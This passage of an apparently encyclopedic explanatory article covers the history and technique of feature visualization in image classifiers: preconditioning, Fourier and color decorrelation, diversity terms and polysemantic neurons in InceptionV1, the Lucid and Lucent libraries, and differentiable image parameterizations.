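An image for CaffeNet has 154,587 values (227 × 227 × 3), far more than the code, so the search covers only a tiny part of the space of possible images. Changing one number in the code changes many pixels in a coordinated way, which makes whole objects much easier to produce. The 2019 survey compares seven methods side by side and rates this one best for natural colors and overall structure, though it describes the judgment as subjective. However, the images had limited variety and resembled the nine photographs that activated each unit most.

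To increase the variety, the group later added a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to turn a noisy input back into a clean one. The difference between its output and its input indicates how to make a code more typical. In simplified form, for a search over images instead of codes, the survey writes each step as three additions to x:

x ← x + ε₁ ∂log *p*(*y*|x)/∂x + ε₂ ∂log *p*(x)/∂x + random noise

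The first addition increases the probability *p*(*y*|x) that the classifier assigns to the class *y*. The second makes the image more plausible, as measured by its probability *p*(x) under the prior. The noise keeps the search from always ending at the same image.

If the two step sizes are equal, the first two additions increase log *p*(*y*|x) + log *p*(x). By Bayes' rule, this sum equals log *p*(x|*y*) plus a constant, where *p*(x|*y*) is the probability of the image given the class. The search then favors images that are typical of the class, which is what a generative model of that class produces. *Feature Visualization* notes that with a prior this strong, even the probability after softmax can be a good objective.

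Some learned priors are weaker. In 2015, Mordvintsev and colleagues experimented with a statistical model of small image patches. That year, Wei and colleagues penalized the distance between each patch of the optimized image and the most similar patches from the training data, which mainly made the colors more realistic.

A strong prior can add things to the image that the classifier never learned. For example, one classifier might recognize bell peppers only by their shiny green skin, while another also uses their outline. In the generator's training photographs, such skin nearly always belongs to a whole pepper, so a search for a code that produces the skin will tend to produce the rest of the pepper too. Both classifiers then yield the same picture, and a viewer can't tell from it which one has learned the outline.

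The arms in the 2015 dumbbell images were evidence of what the classifier had learned, because the program had used only a weak prior about neighboring pixels. A generator trained on photographs of people lifting dumbbells might draw an arm even if the classifier ignored it.

Nguyen and colleagues describe the generator as a general "painter" that should be able to portray whatever the network has learned, recognizable or not. That would answer the objection if the generator could draw pepper skin alone as easily as a whole pepper, but its training on photographs does not guarantee that it can. Researchers can repeat the search without the generator and check which parts of the image remain. This test is not decisive, because a search over pixels may fail to assemble a whole pepper even when the classifier has learned its shape.

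### Preconditioning

Another approach smooths the gradient instead of the image. *Feature Visualization* credits Øygard with introducing this in 2015. Mordvintsev refined it in 2016 in the notebook *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow*. Blurring the image holds back high frequencies until the low ones catch up, which takes many steps. Mordvintsev instead strengthened the low frequencies of the gradient.

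The notebook splits the gradient into bands with a Laplacian pyramid. It blurs the gradient and shrinks it to half size, then enlarges the result and subtracts it from the original, which leaves only the finest detail. It repeats this on the smaller copy, for a total of four rounds. It then divides each of the five bands by its own root mean square, so that all have equal strength however weak the low frequencies were at the start, and adds them back together. With this change, ten steps at each of three image sizes produced a smooth, colorful image.

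Smoothing the gradient slows the growth of high frequencies but, unlike smoothing the image, doesn't stop it while the gradient keeps pushing in the same direction. In the earlier example, the gradient added 1 to each of two waves per step, and the blur multiplied them by 0.99 and 0.5. When the program blurred the image, the waves stopped growing at 100 and 2. If it blurs only the gradient, it adds 0.99 and 0.5 at each step, so the waves reach 990 and 500 after 1,000 steps.

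Olah recognized this as preconditioning, a standard technique in optimization. It amounts to running gradient ascent on a different set of numbers, from which the program computes the image. Let z be these numbers, and let x = *S*z, where *S* is a fixed matrix. If *g* is the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels, the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to z as *S*ᵀ*g*. The matrix *S*ᵀ is the transpose of *S*, with its rows and columns exchanged. A step of size ε changes z by ε*S*ᵀ*g*, and therefore changes the image by:

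Δx = *S*Δz = ε*SS*ᵀ*g*

In the ordinary method, the change is just ε*g*.

Take the earlier two-pixel neuron with the gradient (2, −1), for which an ordinary step brightens the first pixel and darkens the second. Now let z₁ control the brightness the two pixels share and z₂ the difference between them, with double strength for the shared part:

x₁ = 2z₁ + z₂
x₂ = 2z₁ − z₂

The gradient with respect to z is (2 × 2 + 2 × (−1), 1 × 2 − 1 × (−1)) = (2, 3). A step of ε times this gradient changes the image by ε times (7, 1), so both pixels become brighter. The activation still rises, at a rate of 2 × 7 − 1 × 1 = 13.

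The ordinary gradient (2, −1) consists of a shared part (0.5, 0.5) and a difference (1.5, −1.5). The new step (7, 1) consists of (4, 4) and (3, −3). The shared part is now eight times as large and the difference twice as large, so the shared part has grown by a factor of 4 relative to the difference. Using *S* once would give a factor of 2, but the program uses it both when it computes the gradient for z and when it turns z back into an image.

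If *S* is invertible, every image is still available and the same images are best under the objective, but the optimization takes a different path. The direction of steepest ascent depends on how one measures the distance between two images, and changing the coordinates in effect changes that measure. If distance means the largest change to any single pixel, the steepest step moves every pixel by the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues used this step to make adversarial examples, and *Feature Visualization* reports that it increases high frequencies.

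### Fourier coordinates

*Feature Visualization* recommends coordinates in which natural images are decorrelated and whitened. Coordinates are decorrelated when they have no linear relationship with one another, and whitened when they also all vary by the same amount. Pixels are correlated because neighboring pixels usually have similar values. Fourier coefficients are decorrelated as long as the relationship between neighboring pixels is the same everywhere in the image.

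The coefficients still vary by different amounts, because a wave's strength in natural images is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency. The program therefore stores rescaled coefficients as z and multiplies each by 1/frequency before converting them to pixels.

In a row of 128 pixels, the lowest frequency above zero is 1/128 and the highest is 1/2. The program multiplies the lowest-frequency wave by 128 and the highest-frequency wave by 2, a ratio of 64. If the pixel gradient is equally strong at both frequencies, a step of plain gradient ascent changes the lowest-frequency wave 64² = 4,096 times as much as the highest-frequency wave.

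The 2017 images were made with Adam, a variant of gradient ascent that divides each number's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size, so all the numbers in z move by roughly the same amount per step. This cancels the factor from *S*ᵀ and leaves only the one from *S*, so Adam changes the slowest wave about 64 times as much as the fastest.

The formula would scale frequency zero, which represents the average brightness, by an infinite factor. In *Optimization Visualization* (2021), which adapts Lucid's code, the GitHub user ryanholbrook gives frequency zero the same factor as the lowest frequency above it. Diagonal waves in a square image can have frequencies of up to 0.71, so in two dimensions the largest factor is about 91 times the smallest.

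### Decorrelated colors

The Fourier transform removes correlations between positions but not between colors. In photographs, pixels with high red values usually have high green and blue values too, because bright areas are high in all three. A search that treats the colors as independent easily produces garish colors that are rare in photographs.

*Feature Visualization* describes a correction that starts by measuring the covariance matrix *C* of red, green and blue in the training images, which records how much each color varies and how strongly each pair varies together. A Cholesky decomposition writes *C* as *LL*ᵀ, where *L* has only zeros above its diagonal. If u holds three uncorrelated numbers, each with variance 1, the colors *L*u have covariance *C*. The program optimizes u and multiplies it by *L* to get the colors.

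Suppose there were only two colors, each with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.9. Then *L* has the rows (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.44). Raising the first number in u by 1 raises the two colors by 1 and 0.9, so they change almost together. Raising the second number by 1 raises only the second color, by 0.44. The optimizer can still make any combination of the two colors, but unusual ones take more steps.

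The released code differs slightly from the article. In a 2020 Stack Overflow discussion, *how to calculate correlation of colours in a dataset*, Alexander Chebykin pointed out that Lucid's color matrix cannot come from a Cholesky decomposition because it has no zeros above the diagonal. The matrix's name in the code refers to a singular value decomposition, another way to find a matrix *A* with *AA*ᵀ = *C*. Chebykin computed the covariance from images and found that Lucid's matrix reproduced it, apart from a constant factor.

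The choice makes no difference for plain gradient ascent, because a step depends only on *AA*ᵀ, but it matters for Adam, which rescales each number separately. The first column of Lucid's matrix, (0.26, 0.27, 0.27), changes all three colors almost equally and so controls brightness. The second, (0.09, 0, −0.09), shifts color between red and blue, and the third, (0.02, −0.05, 0.03), between green and a mixture of red and blue. The first column is about 3.6 times as long as the second and 7.5 times as long as the third, so under Adam brightness changes much faster than hue.

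After this multiplication, the code applies a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, so the image is valid without clipping. Lucent, a version of Lucid for the PyTorch framework, uses both Fourier coordinates and decorrelated colors by default.

### The 2017 recipe

The images in *Feature Visualization* combine preconditioning with random transformations. Unless the article notes otherwise, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimized each image for 2,560 steps in Fourier coordinates with decorrelated colors, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.05. At every step, they transformed the image in this order:

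1. Pad the image by 16 pixels to avoid artifacts at the edges.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by a factor chosen at random from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees chosen at random from −5 to 5.
5. Shift it again, by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop off the padding.

Most of the images were optimized to activate a whole channel. The method uses no learned prior, so recognizable objects in the images cannot come from a generator. It does favor smooth patterns and natural color combinations, so those are weak evidence of what the network responds to.

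### Whether preconditioning also regularizes

The new images looked better and formed faster, but *Feature Visualization* does not establish why. Preconditioning may only speed up the search, in which case ordinary gradient ascent would eventually reach the same images. Or it may lead the search to a different local maximum, which would make it a form of regularization.

The second possibility arises because the objective has many local maxima. Each has a basin of attraction, the set of starting images from which the search ends there. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018), a later article in Distill, lists easier optimization and altered basins as separate reasons the choice of coordinates affects the result. Suppose a unit responds to both a broad patch of fur and a certain speckle, and strengthening either pattern makes the unit more sensitive to it. Whichever pattern is stronger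 early in the search will then dominate the final image. Coordinates that favor slow waves make the fur grow stronger faster at the start.

*Feature Visualization* reports that ordinary gradient ascent keeps improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, which supports the first explanation. Gradient ascent has evidently not converged and is just moving very slowly, but this doesn't show where it would end up.

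The preconditioner seems to reduce high-frequency patterns even when all other regularization is off, which supports the second explanation, that it changes which maximum the search reaches. This evidence isn't conclusive either, because a search that builds up low-frequency patterns first will produce less noisy images at every stage before it converges, even if it is heading for the same noisy maximum.

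A decisive test would run both searches from the same starting image until neither changed any more, then compare the results. The article reports no such test, and describes even ordinary comparisons as hard to make fair because the result depends on settings such as the learning rate. If a search stops after 2,560 steps, well short of any maximum, the distinction largely disappears, because the amount of noise in the image depends on how fast the high frequencies grow.

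## 2017: what feature visualization showed inside InceptionV1

After getting the noise under control, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made an optimized image for every channel from mixed3a to mixed5b, which the textbook chapter *Learned Features* counts as over 5,000 channels. The images appeared with *Feature Visualization* in November 2017. They illustrated what each layer detects and raised doubts about whether single neurons are the right thing to study.

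### What the program maximizes

The article lists five quantities, called objectives, that a program can maximize. In the formulas below, *a*(x, y, z) is the activation of channel z at position (x, y) of the chosen layer, and s_k is the logit of class k.

| Objective | Formula | What the image shows |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | *a*(x, y, z) | What one channel responds to at one position |
| Channel | Σ *a*(x, y, z) over all positions | What one channel responds to anywhere in the image |
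| Layer (DeepDream) | Σ *a*(x, y, z)² over all positions and channels | What activates the layer as a whole |
| Class logit | s_k | Evidence for one class |
| Class probability | exp(s_k) / Σ exp(s_j) over all classes j | Evidence for one class relative to all the others |

Most of the article's images use the channel objective. In mixed3a, each neuron depends on only a small patch of the input, so a channel's image repeats one small texture. By mixed4c, the patterns are complex enough that a single neuron's image is often easier to understand than a channel's.

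A program can also minimize an activation. *Learned Features* shows the result for unit 484 in mixed4d, which responds most strongly to wheels. The minimized image contains something like eyes. Minimization works only on the values before ReLU, which can be negative.

Optimizing a class's logit gives better images than optimizing its probability. The standard explanation comes from Simonyan and colleagues, who tried both in 2013: the search can raise a probability by lowering other classes' logits. Under softmax, if p_k is the probability of class k, raising its own logit increases p_k at a rate of p_k(1 − p_k), and lowering the logit of another class j increases it at a rate of p_k × p_j. The rates for the other classes always add up to the rate for class k, so the gradient gives as much weight to suppressing the other classes as to building up the chosen one. With logits of 2, 1 and 0,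 for example, the rate for raising the first logit is 0.22, and the rates for lowering the other two are 0.16 and 0.06.

The second explanation is that softmax is simply hard to optimize through. If all 1,000 logits are equal, p_k is 0.001 and every rate is close to zero. The usual remedy is to maximize the logarithm of the probability:

log p_k = s_k − log Σ exp(s_j)

The derivative of the log probability with respect to the chosen logit is 1 − p_k, which stays near 1 when p_k is small. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert tried optimizing the log probability, a remedy known as the LogSumExp trick, and it seemed no better than optimizing raw probabilities. This result counts against the second explanation but fits the first, because the log probability still rises when other logits fall.

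### From edges to objects

Google's announcement of the article, also titled *Feature Visualization*, describes a progression through the network from edges to textures, patterns, parts and whole objects. The edge detectors are in the first convolutional layers. *Feature Visualization — Appendix* covers the nine blocks that follow and gives examples from most of them:

| Block | What the optimized images show | Examples |
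|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | Simple textures | |
| mixed3b | More complex textures, still very local | |
| mixed4a | Complex patterns and some parts of objects | Bookshelves, dog eyes, birds |
| mixed4b | Parts of objects, sometimes with their surroundings | Billiard balls, trees between sky and ground |
| mixed4c | Objects and scenes | Wheels, palm trees, houses, dogs on leashes |
| mixed4d | More specific concepts | Dog snouts, snake heads, restaurant dishes |
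| mixed4e | Particular species and complex textures | Turtle shells, cat fur, ice cream and bread |
| mixed5a | Specific concepts, in images that are harder to read | Candles, brass instruments, traffic lights |
| mixed5b | Mostly "nonsensical collages" | |

These labels are the team's own readings of selected images, but a separate study that used only dataset examples found a similar progression. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) used short descriptions that people wrote for the units of an AlexNet trained to recognize places. In the first layer, 36 of the 57 interpretable units responded to colors and 2 to objects. In the fifth, 12 of 194 responded to colors and 114 to objects.

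According to the announcement, the network also uses edges to detect textures, and textures to detect patterns. The images alone don't establish this, because they show what a unit responds to but not how it computes its response. Olah and Satyanarayan acknowledged in 2018 that the article had not shown how neurons connect to what the network does in practice.

### Optimized images or photographs

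*Feature Visualization* argues that optimization is more informative than searching for dataset examples because it separates the causes of an activation from things that merely occur alongside them, such as the branch in the earlier bird example. The article gives four examples from mixed4a, where it uses "neuron" to mean a whole channel. The photographs for unit 6 suggest that it detects baseballs, but the optimized image suggests stripes. For unit 240, the photographs suggest animal faces and the optimized image suggests snouts. The corresponding pairs are clouds and fluffiness for unit 453, and buildings and sky for unit 492.

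The article presents the four cases only as questions and does not report testing them directly, for example by showing the network striped cloth to check unit 6. In 2020 researchers began to test whether people learn more from optimized images than from dataset examples.

Optimization is also more flexible. Researchers can use it to study how a picture would have to change to activate a second neuron as well, or how the pattern for one unit develops during training.

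Photographs show more variety than optimized images, because researchers can sort them by activation and look at weak and moderate responses as well as the strongest. Optimization usually produces one extreme image, which may show only one facet of a unit (one of several kinds of picture that activate it). Erhan's group had tried nine random starts and mostly got the same image, so new starts don't reliably reveal the other facets.

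Two groups had already used a dataset to try to find facets. Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, clustered the pictures of a class by their activations in a late layer. While generating an image for a cluster, they switched off the units in that layer that were inactive for the cluster. The resulting images showed the same kind of object at different scales, from different angles and in different colors.

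*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* used clusters to choose starting points instead. For each class, the program sorted about 1,300 training pictures into ten clusters, averaged the 15 pictures nearest the center of each, and started a search from each average. For the class "grocery store", this produced rows of fruit and vegetables, a scene with a cashier, and a storefront seen from the parking lot. But the starting point did not always determine the outcome. Starting from a stuffed or cut-open pepper produced a whole one, and for one hidden unit, starting images of a photocopier and a truck both turned into a yellow dog.

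### The diversity term

Mordvintsev introduced a simpler method, and Olah refined it. The method optimizes several images for the same unit at once, with a diversity term in the objective that grows as the images become less alike.

The term compares images by their Gram matrices, an idea from style transfer, a technique for repainting a photograph in the style of another picture. The entry for channels i and j is:

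G_ij = Σ *a*(x, y, i) × *a*(x, y, j)

The sum runs over all positions in the layer, so an entry is large when both channels are strongly active at the same positions, wherever those positions are. The program therefore gains little by moving the same pattern to another part of the image.

To compare two images p and q, the program writes each matrix as one long vector, vec(G), and computes the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The diversity term is the negative sum over all pairs:

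C = −Σ_p Σ_(q≠p) vec(G_p) · vec(G_q) / (‖vec(G_p)‖ ‖vec(G_q)‖)

Suppose a layer has two channels and two positions. In the first image, channel 1 has an activation of 2 on the left, channel 2 has an activation of 1 on the right, and the other activations are zero. The Gram matrix has the rows (4, 0) and (0, 1). A second image with left and right swapped has the same matrix, so the similarity is 1. If both channels are instead active on the left, the rows are (4, 2) and (2, 1), and the similarity to the first image falls to about 0.82. The formula divides by the lengths of the vectors, so doubling every activation in one image would not change the similarity.

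Unit 143 in mixed4a shows why it helps to generate several images for one unit. Its ordinary optimized image contains eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggest the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some of the images have no eyes, and one has edges that curve upward, but they all have the texture of fur. The dataset examples broadly confirm that the unit responds to this texture, and one of them is a spoon whose texture and color resemble dog fur.

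The images without eyes are the most informative. If they activate the unit strongly, then strong activation does not require eyes. An image with eyes is weaker evidence that eyes matter, because the article says the pressure to make images different can cause unrelated things to appear, and gives eyes as its example.

In later layers, the diversity term can bring out different kinds of object. For unit 9 in mixed5a, it produced several types of ball, but the images did not cleanly separate soccer balls from golf or tennis balls. The team acknowledged that the term can make images differ in unnatural ways. Clustering a dataset can split facets more naturally, but may be less helpful for predicting how the network behaves on other data. The diversity term could also take other forms, and the team did not yet understand their relative benefits.

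### Units that respond to unrelated things

All the images for unit 9 show balls, but those for unit 55 in mixed4e show cats, foxes and cars. Researchers now call units like unit 55 polysemantic.

*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* had reported a possible case in 2016, in a late layer of a network like AlexNet. The image for one neuron looked like a mix of a turtle and a scuba diver, and its strongest dataset examples also included whales and sharks. The neuron might detect anything underwater, or the clusters used as starting points might have mixed several facets. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune applied two attribution methods to such neurons but could not settle the question.

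AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* describes a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, with no known feature that would explain all three.

The appendix reports that some units from mixed4d onward respond to unrelated concepts. Many of the mixtures in mixed4e still make visual sense. One unit responds to both sombreros and satellite dishes, and another to both turtle shells and fretted instruments. The article does not estimate how many units are as mixed as unit 55.

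Unit 55 makes it hard to explain the network one neuron at a time. Its activation alone doesn't distinguish a cat from a car, so later layers have to combine it with other units. Suppose a second unit responds to cats and birds, and each unit outputs 1 for anything it responds to. The two activations then add up to 2 for a cat but only 1 for a car or a bird, so the network represents "cat" by a combination of neurons. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives this spreading of each feature over several neurons as one explanation of polysemantic neurons. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert concluded that neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units".

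### Neurons as directions

"Feature Visualization" proposed treating both neurons and combinations of neurons as directions in activation space. This space has one axis for each channel of a layer, so the activations at one position form a vector in it. A single channel corresponds to the direction of one axis, a basis vector, and the sum of two channels corresponds to the direction halfway between their axes. The dot product of a direction with the activation vector measures how strongly an image activates that direction.

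In 2013, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* reported that single neurons are no easier to interpret than other directions in activation space. If that is true, there is no reason to study single neurons. Szegedy and colleagues chose random directions in networks trained on handwritten digits and on ImageNet, then looked at the held-out images that activated each direction most. The images for a random direction had as much in common as those for a single neuron. For example, the digits that most activated one random direction had a loop at the lower left. They judged this by eye from a few sets of images.

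In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues replaced that judgment with a measurement. Their dataset labels 1,197 concepts, from colors to scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. For each channel, they took the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5% and compared them with the regions labeled as a given concept. The score, intersection over union, is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover. They counted a channel as a detector for the concept if the score exceeded 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since two 100-pixel regions that share only 10 pixels score 10/190, or about 0.05.

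They then applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new channel was a weighted sum of the old ones. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops.

If one channel responds to dogs and a second to cars, a dog gives the activations (1, 0) and a car gives (0, 1). After a rotation by 45 degrees, the dog gives (0.71, −0.71) and the car gives (0.71, 0.71). The first new channel now responds equally to both, much as unit 55 responds to cats and cars. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can reverse it. In an AlexNet trained on places, Zhou and colleagues rotated the output of the convolutional layers and retrained the layers after it. Accuracy was 51.7%, compared with 51.9% after the same retraining without rotation.

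The network could therefore have worked just as well with uninterpretable channels, but training produced channels that matched human concepts far more often than random directions did. Zhou and colleagues also found a possible reason why Szegedy and colleagues had missed this difference in 2013. The earlier study had looked only at the images that activated each direction most strongly. For some random directions, such as one that seemed to detect heads, those images looked highly consistent, but the direction matched the concept less well across the whole dataset.

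*Feature Visualization* reports that random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than single neurons, and describes this as broadly consistent with both studies. It gives no counts, and the random directions it displays are hand-picked.

The rotation test does not show that neurons are the best units of analysis. It assigned each channel only its best-matching concept, so a channel that responded to both cats and cars could still count as a cat detector. It also compared neurons only with random directions, and chosen directions might do better than either. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) later clustered activations to find directions that scored higher than individual neurons on an index based on image similarity. Other researchers have since used sparse autoencoders to search for such directions in InceptionV1.

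### Adding and interpolating neurons

In 2017, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert explored directions in activation space by combining neurons. They added the objective for a channel that responds to black-and-white pictures to the objective for one that responds to mosaics. When they optimized an image for the sum, they got a black-and-white mosaic.

A blended image suggests that one pattern can activate both channels fairly strongly at once, because the search could instead have filled half the image with each channel's own pattern. Suppose each pattern gives its own channel an activation of 1 at every position and the other channel 0. Splitting the image then gives an average total of 1 per position, so a merged pattern does better only if the two channels' activations add up to more than 1.

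To interpolate between two channels, the team gave them different weights:

(1 − t) × (first channel's objective) + t × (second channel's objective)

As t goes from 0 to 1, the image changes from one channel's pattern to the other's. In the announcement's example, artistic swirls become lizard eyes. *Feature Visualization* shows another interpolation, between units 476 and 460 in mixed4a.

These sequences look smooth partly because of the method. The program computes each frame partly from numbers that all the frames share, and adds a small objective that makes the frames' activations in lower layers similar. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used both techniques to make the sequences look better, so a smooth transition is weak evidence that the network represents the stages in between.

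Pairs of channels also cover very little of what a layer can represent. Mixed4a has 512 channels and therefore 130,816 possible pairs, but a real picture involves hundreds of directions at once. The team wrote that they had "almost no clue" how to select meaningful directions, or whether any directions were particularly meaningful.

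## 2018: the Lucid library and new ways to represent an image

On March 6, 2018, Google released Lucid, a Python library for making optimized images like those in *Feature Visualization*. The 2015 DeepDream notebook ran one procedure with a few adjustable settings. Lucid's main function, `render_vis`, instead takes five separate parts, and users can replace any of them without changing the others:

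- the model, which is the trained network under study
- the objective, the quantity to maximize
- the image parameterization, the numbers from which the program computes the image
- the random transformations applied at each step
- the optimizer, the rule for updating the numbers

### One call, step by step

The first example in Lucid's tutorial is a single line: `render.render_vis(model, "mixed4a_pre_relu:476")`. It makes an image for channel 476 of mixed4a, which another Lucid notebook labels "art". The call names only a model and an objective, so the library uses its defaults for everything else:

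1. It turns the text into an objective, the average activation of channel 476 over all positions. "Pre_relu" selects the values before ReLU. After ReLU, an inactive neuron outputs zero and has a gradient of zero, so the search might have nothing to follow at the start.
2. It creates random Fourier coefficients for a picture of 128 by 128 pixels.
3. It rescales the coefficients, converts them to pixels, mixes the colors and applies the sigmoid.
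4. It transforms the picture at random. By default, Lucent, the PyTorch version, adds a gray border of 12 pixels, shifts the picture by up to 8 pixels, scales it by a factor between 0.9 and 1.1, rotates it by up to 10 degrees and shifts it again by up to 4 pixels.
5. It converts the pixel values to the range InceptionV1 expects, from −117 to 138, and runs the network as far as mixed4a.
6. It computes the gradient of the objective for every Fourier coefficient, and the optimizer updates the coefficients.
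7. It repeats steps 3 to 6 until it has made 512 updates, then displays the image.

The tutorial replaces one part at a time and prints the value of the objective after 512 steps:

| Channel in mixed4a | Setting | Final value |
|---|---|---|
| 476 | Defaults | 1,151 |
| 476 | No transformations | 2,420 |
| 476 | Shifts of up to 2 pixels only | 1,853 |
| 2 | Pixels as the parameterization | 809 |
| 2 | Fourier coefficients and decorrelated colors | 1,191 |

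The search scores highest without transformations, because it can then use patterns that work only at exact pixel positions. A higher score therefore doesn't mean a more informative image. For channel 2, the Fourier version scores 47% higher with the same objective and transformations. This supports the view that preconditioning speeds up the search, although 512 steps are too few to show whether both versions would end at the same image.

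### Adding and weighting objectives

Lucid lets users add and subtract objectives and multiply them by numbers. The tutorial optimizes the sum of channels 476 and 465 of mixed4a and reaches 2,312. Optimized separately, the channels reach 1,151 and 1,785. An image split between the two patterns could hardly exceed 1,785, so some patterns probably activate both channels, as with the black-and-white mosaic. The comparison is rough because each value comes from a single short run.

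A program can also optimize several images at once, each with its own objective. To interpolate between two channels, a Lucid notebook optimizes five images together and shifts the weights on the two channels by 0.25 from one image to the next. To produce varied images of unit 9 in mixed5a, Lucid's code optimizes four together and subtracts 100 times a measure of their similarity from the channel objective.

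Older regularizers fit the same scheme. Lucent includes an objective whose gradient step blurs the image slightly, so users can add the blurring method from 2014 to any visualization.

### Ready models and notebooks

Lucid came with a collection of trained networks, which had grown to 27 vision models by version 0.3. The models share one interface, so a user can switch from InceptionV1 to InceptionV4 by changing the model and the name of the layer.

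Google also released notebooks that run in a browser through Colab, its hosted service for running code. Olah and Satyanarayan explained that readers could reproduce the figures from *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* by clicking a button, without installing anything. The other Distill articles on the method also came with notebooks.

### Optimizing anything that produces an image

In July 2018, Mordvintsev, Nicola Pezzotti, Schubert and Olah published *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* in Distill. The article extends the change of coordinates behind the Fourier images. There, a fixed matrix *S* converted the numbers z into an image. The conversion can instead be any function *P*, as long as it is differentiable, meaning that the program can compute how each pixel changes with each number:

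x = *P*(z), gradient with respect to z = *J*ᵀ*g*

Here *g* is the gradient with respect to the pixels, and *J* is the matrix of the pixels' derivatives with respect to z. Neural network software computes this product automatically, so a researcher only has to write *P*.

The choice of *P* affects the path of the search. It can also restrict the search to certain kinds of image, or make the program optimize a different object, such as the surface of a 3D model.

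**Style transfer without VGG.** Style transfer searches for an image whose activations match a photograph's at each position and whose Gram matrices match a painting's. In 2018 almost everyone used variants of VGG, a classifier from Oxford, because other networks gave poor results. Some people thought VGG's size let it keep information that other networks discard, while others pointed out that it shrinks the image less aggressively.

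Mordvintsev and colleagues suspected that checkerboard patterns in some networks' gradients made optimization for style transfer harder. They optimized scaled Fourier coefficients instead of pixels and got attractive results from InceptionV1, which had not produced them before. This suggests that InceptionV1 had kept enough information about style and that earlier optimization had failed to use it. However, Lucid's notebook for this method also applies random transformations, which many other implementations lack, so the Fourier coefficients may not account for all of the improvement.

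**Aligned images.** Olah developed the shared numbers that make interpolations between channels look smooth. Without them, an eye may appear in a different place in each frame. The formula is:

frame *i* = sigmoid(unique part *i* + shared part)

The article illustrates the effect by minimizing (z² − 1)², which has minima at 1 and −1, for two numbers, x and y. If x starts at 0.5 and y at −0.1 and they are optimized separately, x moves to 1 and y to −1. Now let x = u + s and y = v + s, where s is shared. The function's slope is −1.5 at x and about 0.4 at y. A small step therefore changes y in proportion to 1.5 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.7, so y moves upward and both numbers end at 1. Sharing s keeps every solution available but makes the search more likely to find one in which x and y are equal.

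Lucid's interpolation notebook builds each frame partly from several low-resolution images shared between frames, with grids of 8 to 64 positions per side. The shared images set the layout, and each frame's own coefficients add the detail. In one sequence, a yellow swirl stays in place as it turns into an eye.

A compositional pattern producing network, or CPPN, is a small neural network that takes the coordinates of a point and returns its color. Running it on every point of a grid produces an image of any resolution. The program optimizes the CPPN's weights by backpropagating through the classifier to the image and then through the CPPN.

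Each weight affects the whole picture, so large shapes appear first and fine details later. The results look like paintings made with moving lights. Deeper CPPNs produce finer details, and gradually changing the weights of one trained CPPN into those of another produces an animation. The images are interesting mainly as art. Unlike the generators of 2016, a CPPN has not learned from photographs, so it cannot add a familiar object on its own. But its design makes certain shapes more likely, so finding them in an image is weak evidence about the classifier.

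**Transparency.** An image optimized for one neuron doesn't show which parts of the picture matter to it. Mordvintsev's solution was to give each pixel an opacity α between 0 and 1 and place the image over a background:

visible color = α × image color + (1 − α) × background color

The background changes at random at every step, so a transparent area is one where almost anything could appear. If the background stayed black, the optimizer could use transparent pixels to produce black. To keep the image from becoming fully opaque, the program multiplies the objective by 1 minus the average opacity.

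Suppose a fully opaque picture gives an activation of 10. Its score is 10 × 0 = 0. If only the quarter of the picture with the main pattern is opaque and the activation falls to 9, the score is 9 × 0.75 = 6.75. Making another 1% of the picture transparent would raise the multiplier from 0.75 to 0.76, a gain of about 1.3%, so that area stays opaque only if removing it would reduce the activation by more than about 1.3%. Transparent areas may therefore still have a small effect on the neuron's activation.

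**Textures on 3D objects.** A 3D model consists of triangles, and a flat image called a texture supplies their colors. Optimizing the texture as an ordinary picture and then wrapping it around the object leaves visible seams and patterns that vary in size and direction. Mordvintsev and colleagues instead rendered the object from a random angle at every step and used the gradient for the rendered picture to update the corresponding parts of the texture. This removed the seams and gave the patterns a consistent direction.

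They used the same method to apply painting styles to a model of a rabbit. Because each view was optimized separately, the process tended to put stars in every view when the style came from van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. To prevent this, they compared the painting's Gram matrices with a running average over recent views. They also 3D-printed one of the designs. The method resembles one that Athalye and colleagues used in 2017 to make physical adversarial examples, which also had to work from many angles.

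### What became of the code

Lucid requires version 1 of TensorFlow, Google's software for neural networks, and Lucid's volunteer maintainers did not support version 2. The notebooks selected the old version with a Colab command. The developer of a modified copy of Lucid that runs on TensorFlow 2 says Colab no longer supports that command, so the original notebooks no longer run there unchanged. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the repository as archived, with its last change on February 6, 2023.

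The most direct successor is Lucent, which Lim Swee Kiat adapted from Lucid in 2020 and Tom Lieberum developed further. It has had maintenance problems too. By late 2024, the developer of a fork thought Lucent had been abandoned and reported that it failed with the libraries Colab was then using. Ecosyste.ms records a later change to Lucent on March 21, 2025, when it was still described as "pre-alpha".

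Researchers have kept using the method through Lucent and other libraries. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used Lucent with small changes to its copy of the network. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) used Lucid's ten transformations with Xplique, a newer library that also lets users combine weighted objectives. *Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence* (2026) applied the method to a network that counts bacterial colonies, using images of 128 by 128 pixels, 512 steps and a learning rate of 0.05, much as in Lucid's notebooks.

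### OpenAI Microscope

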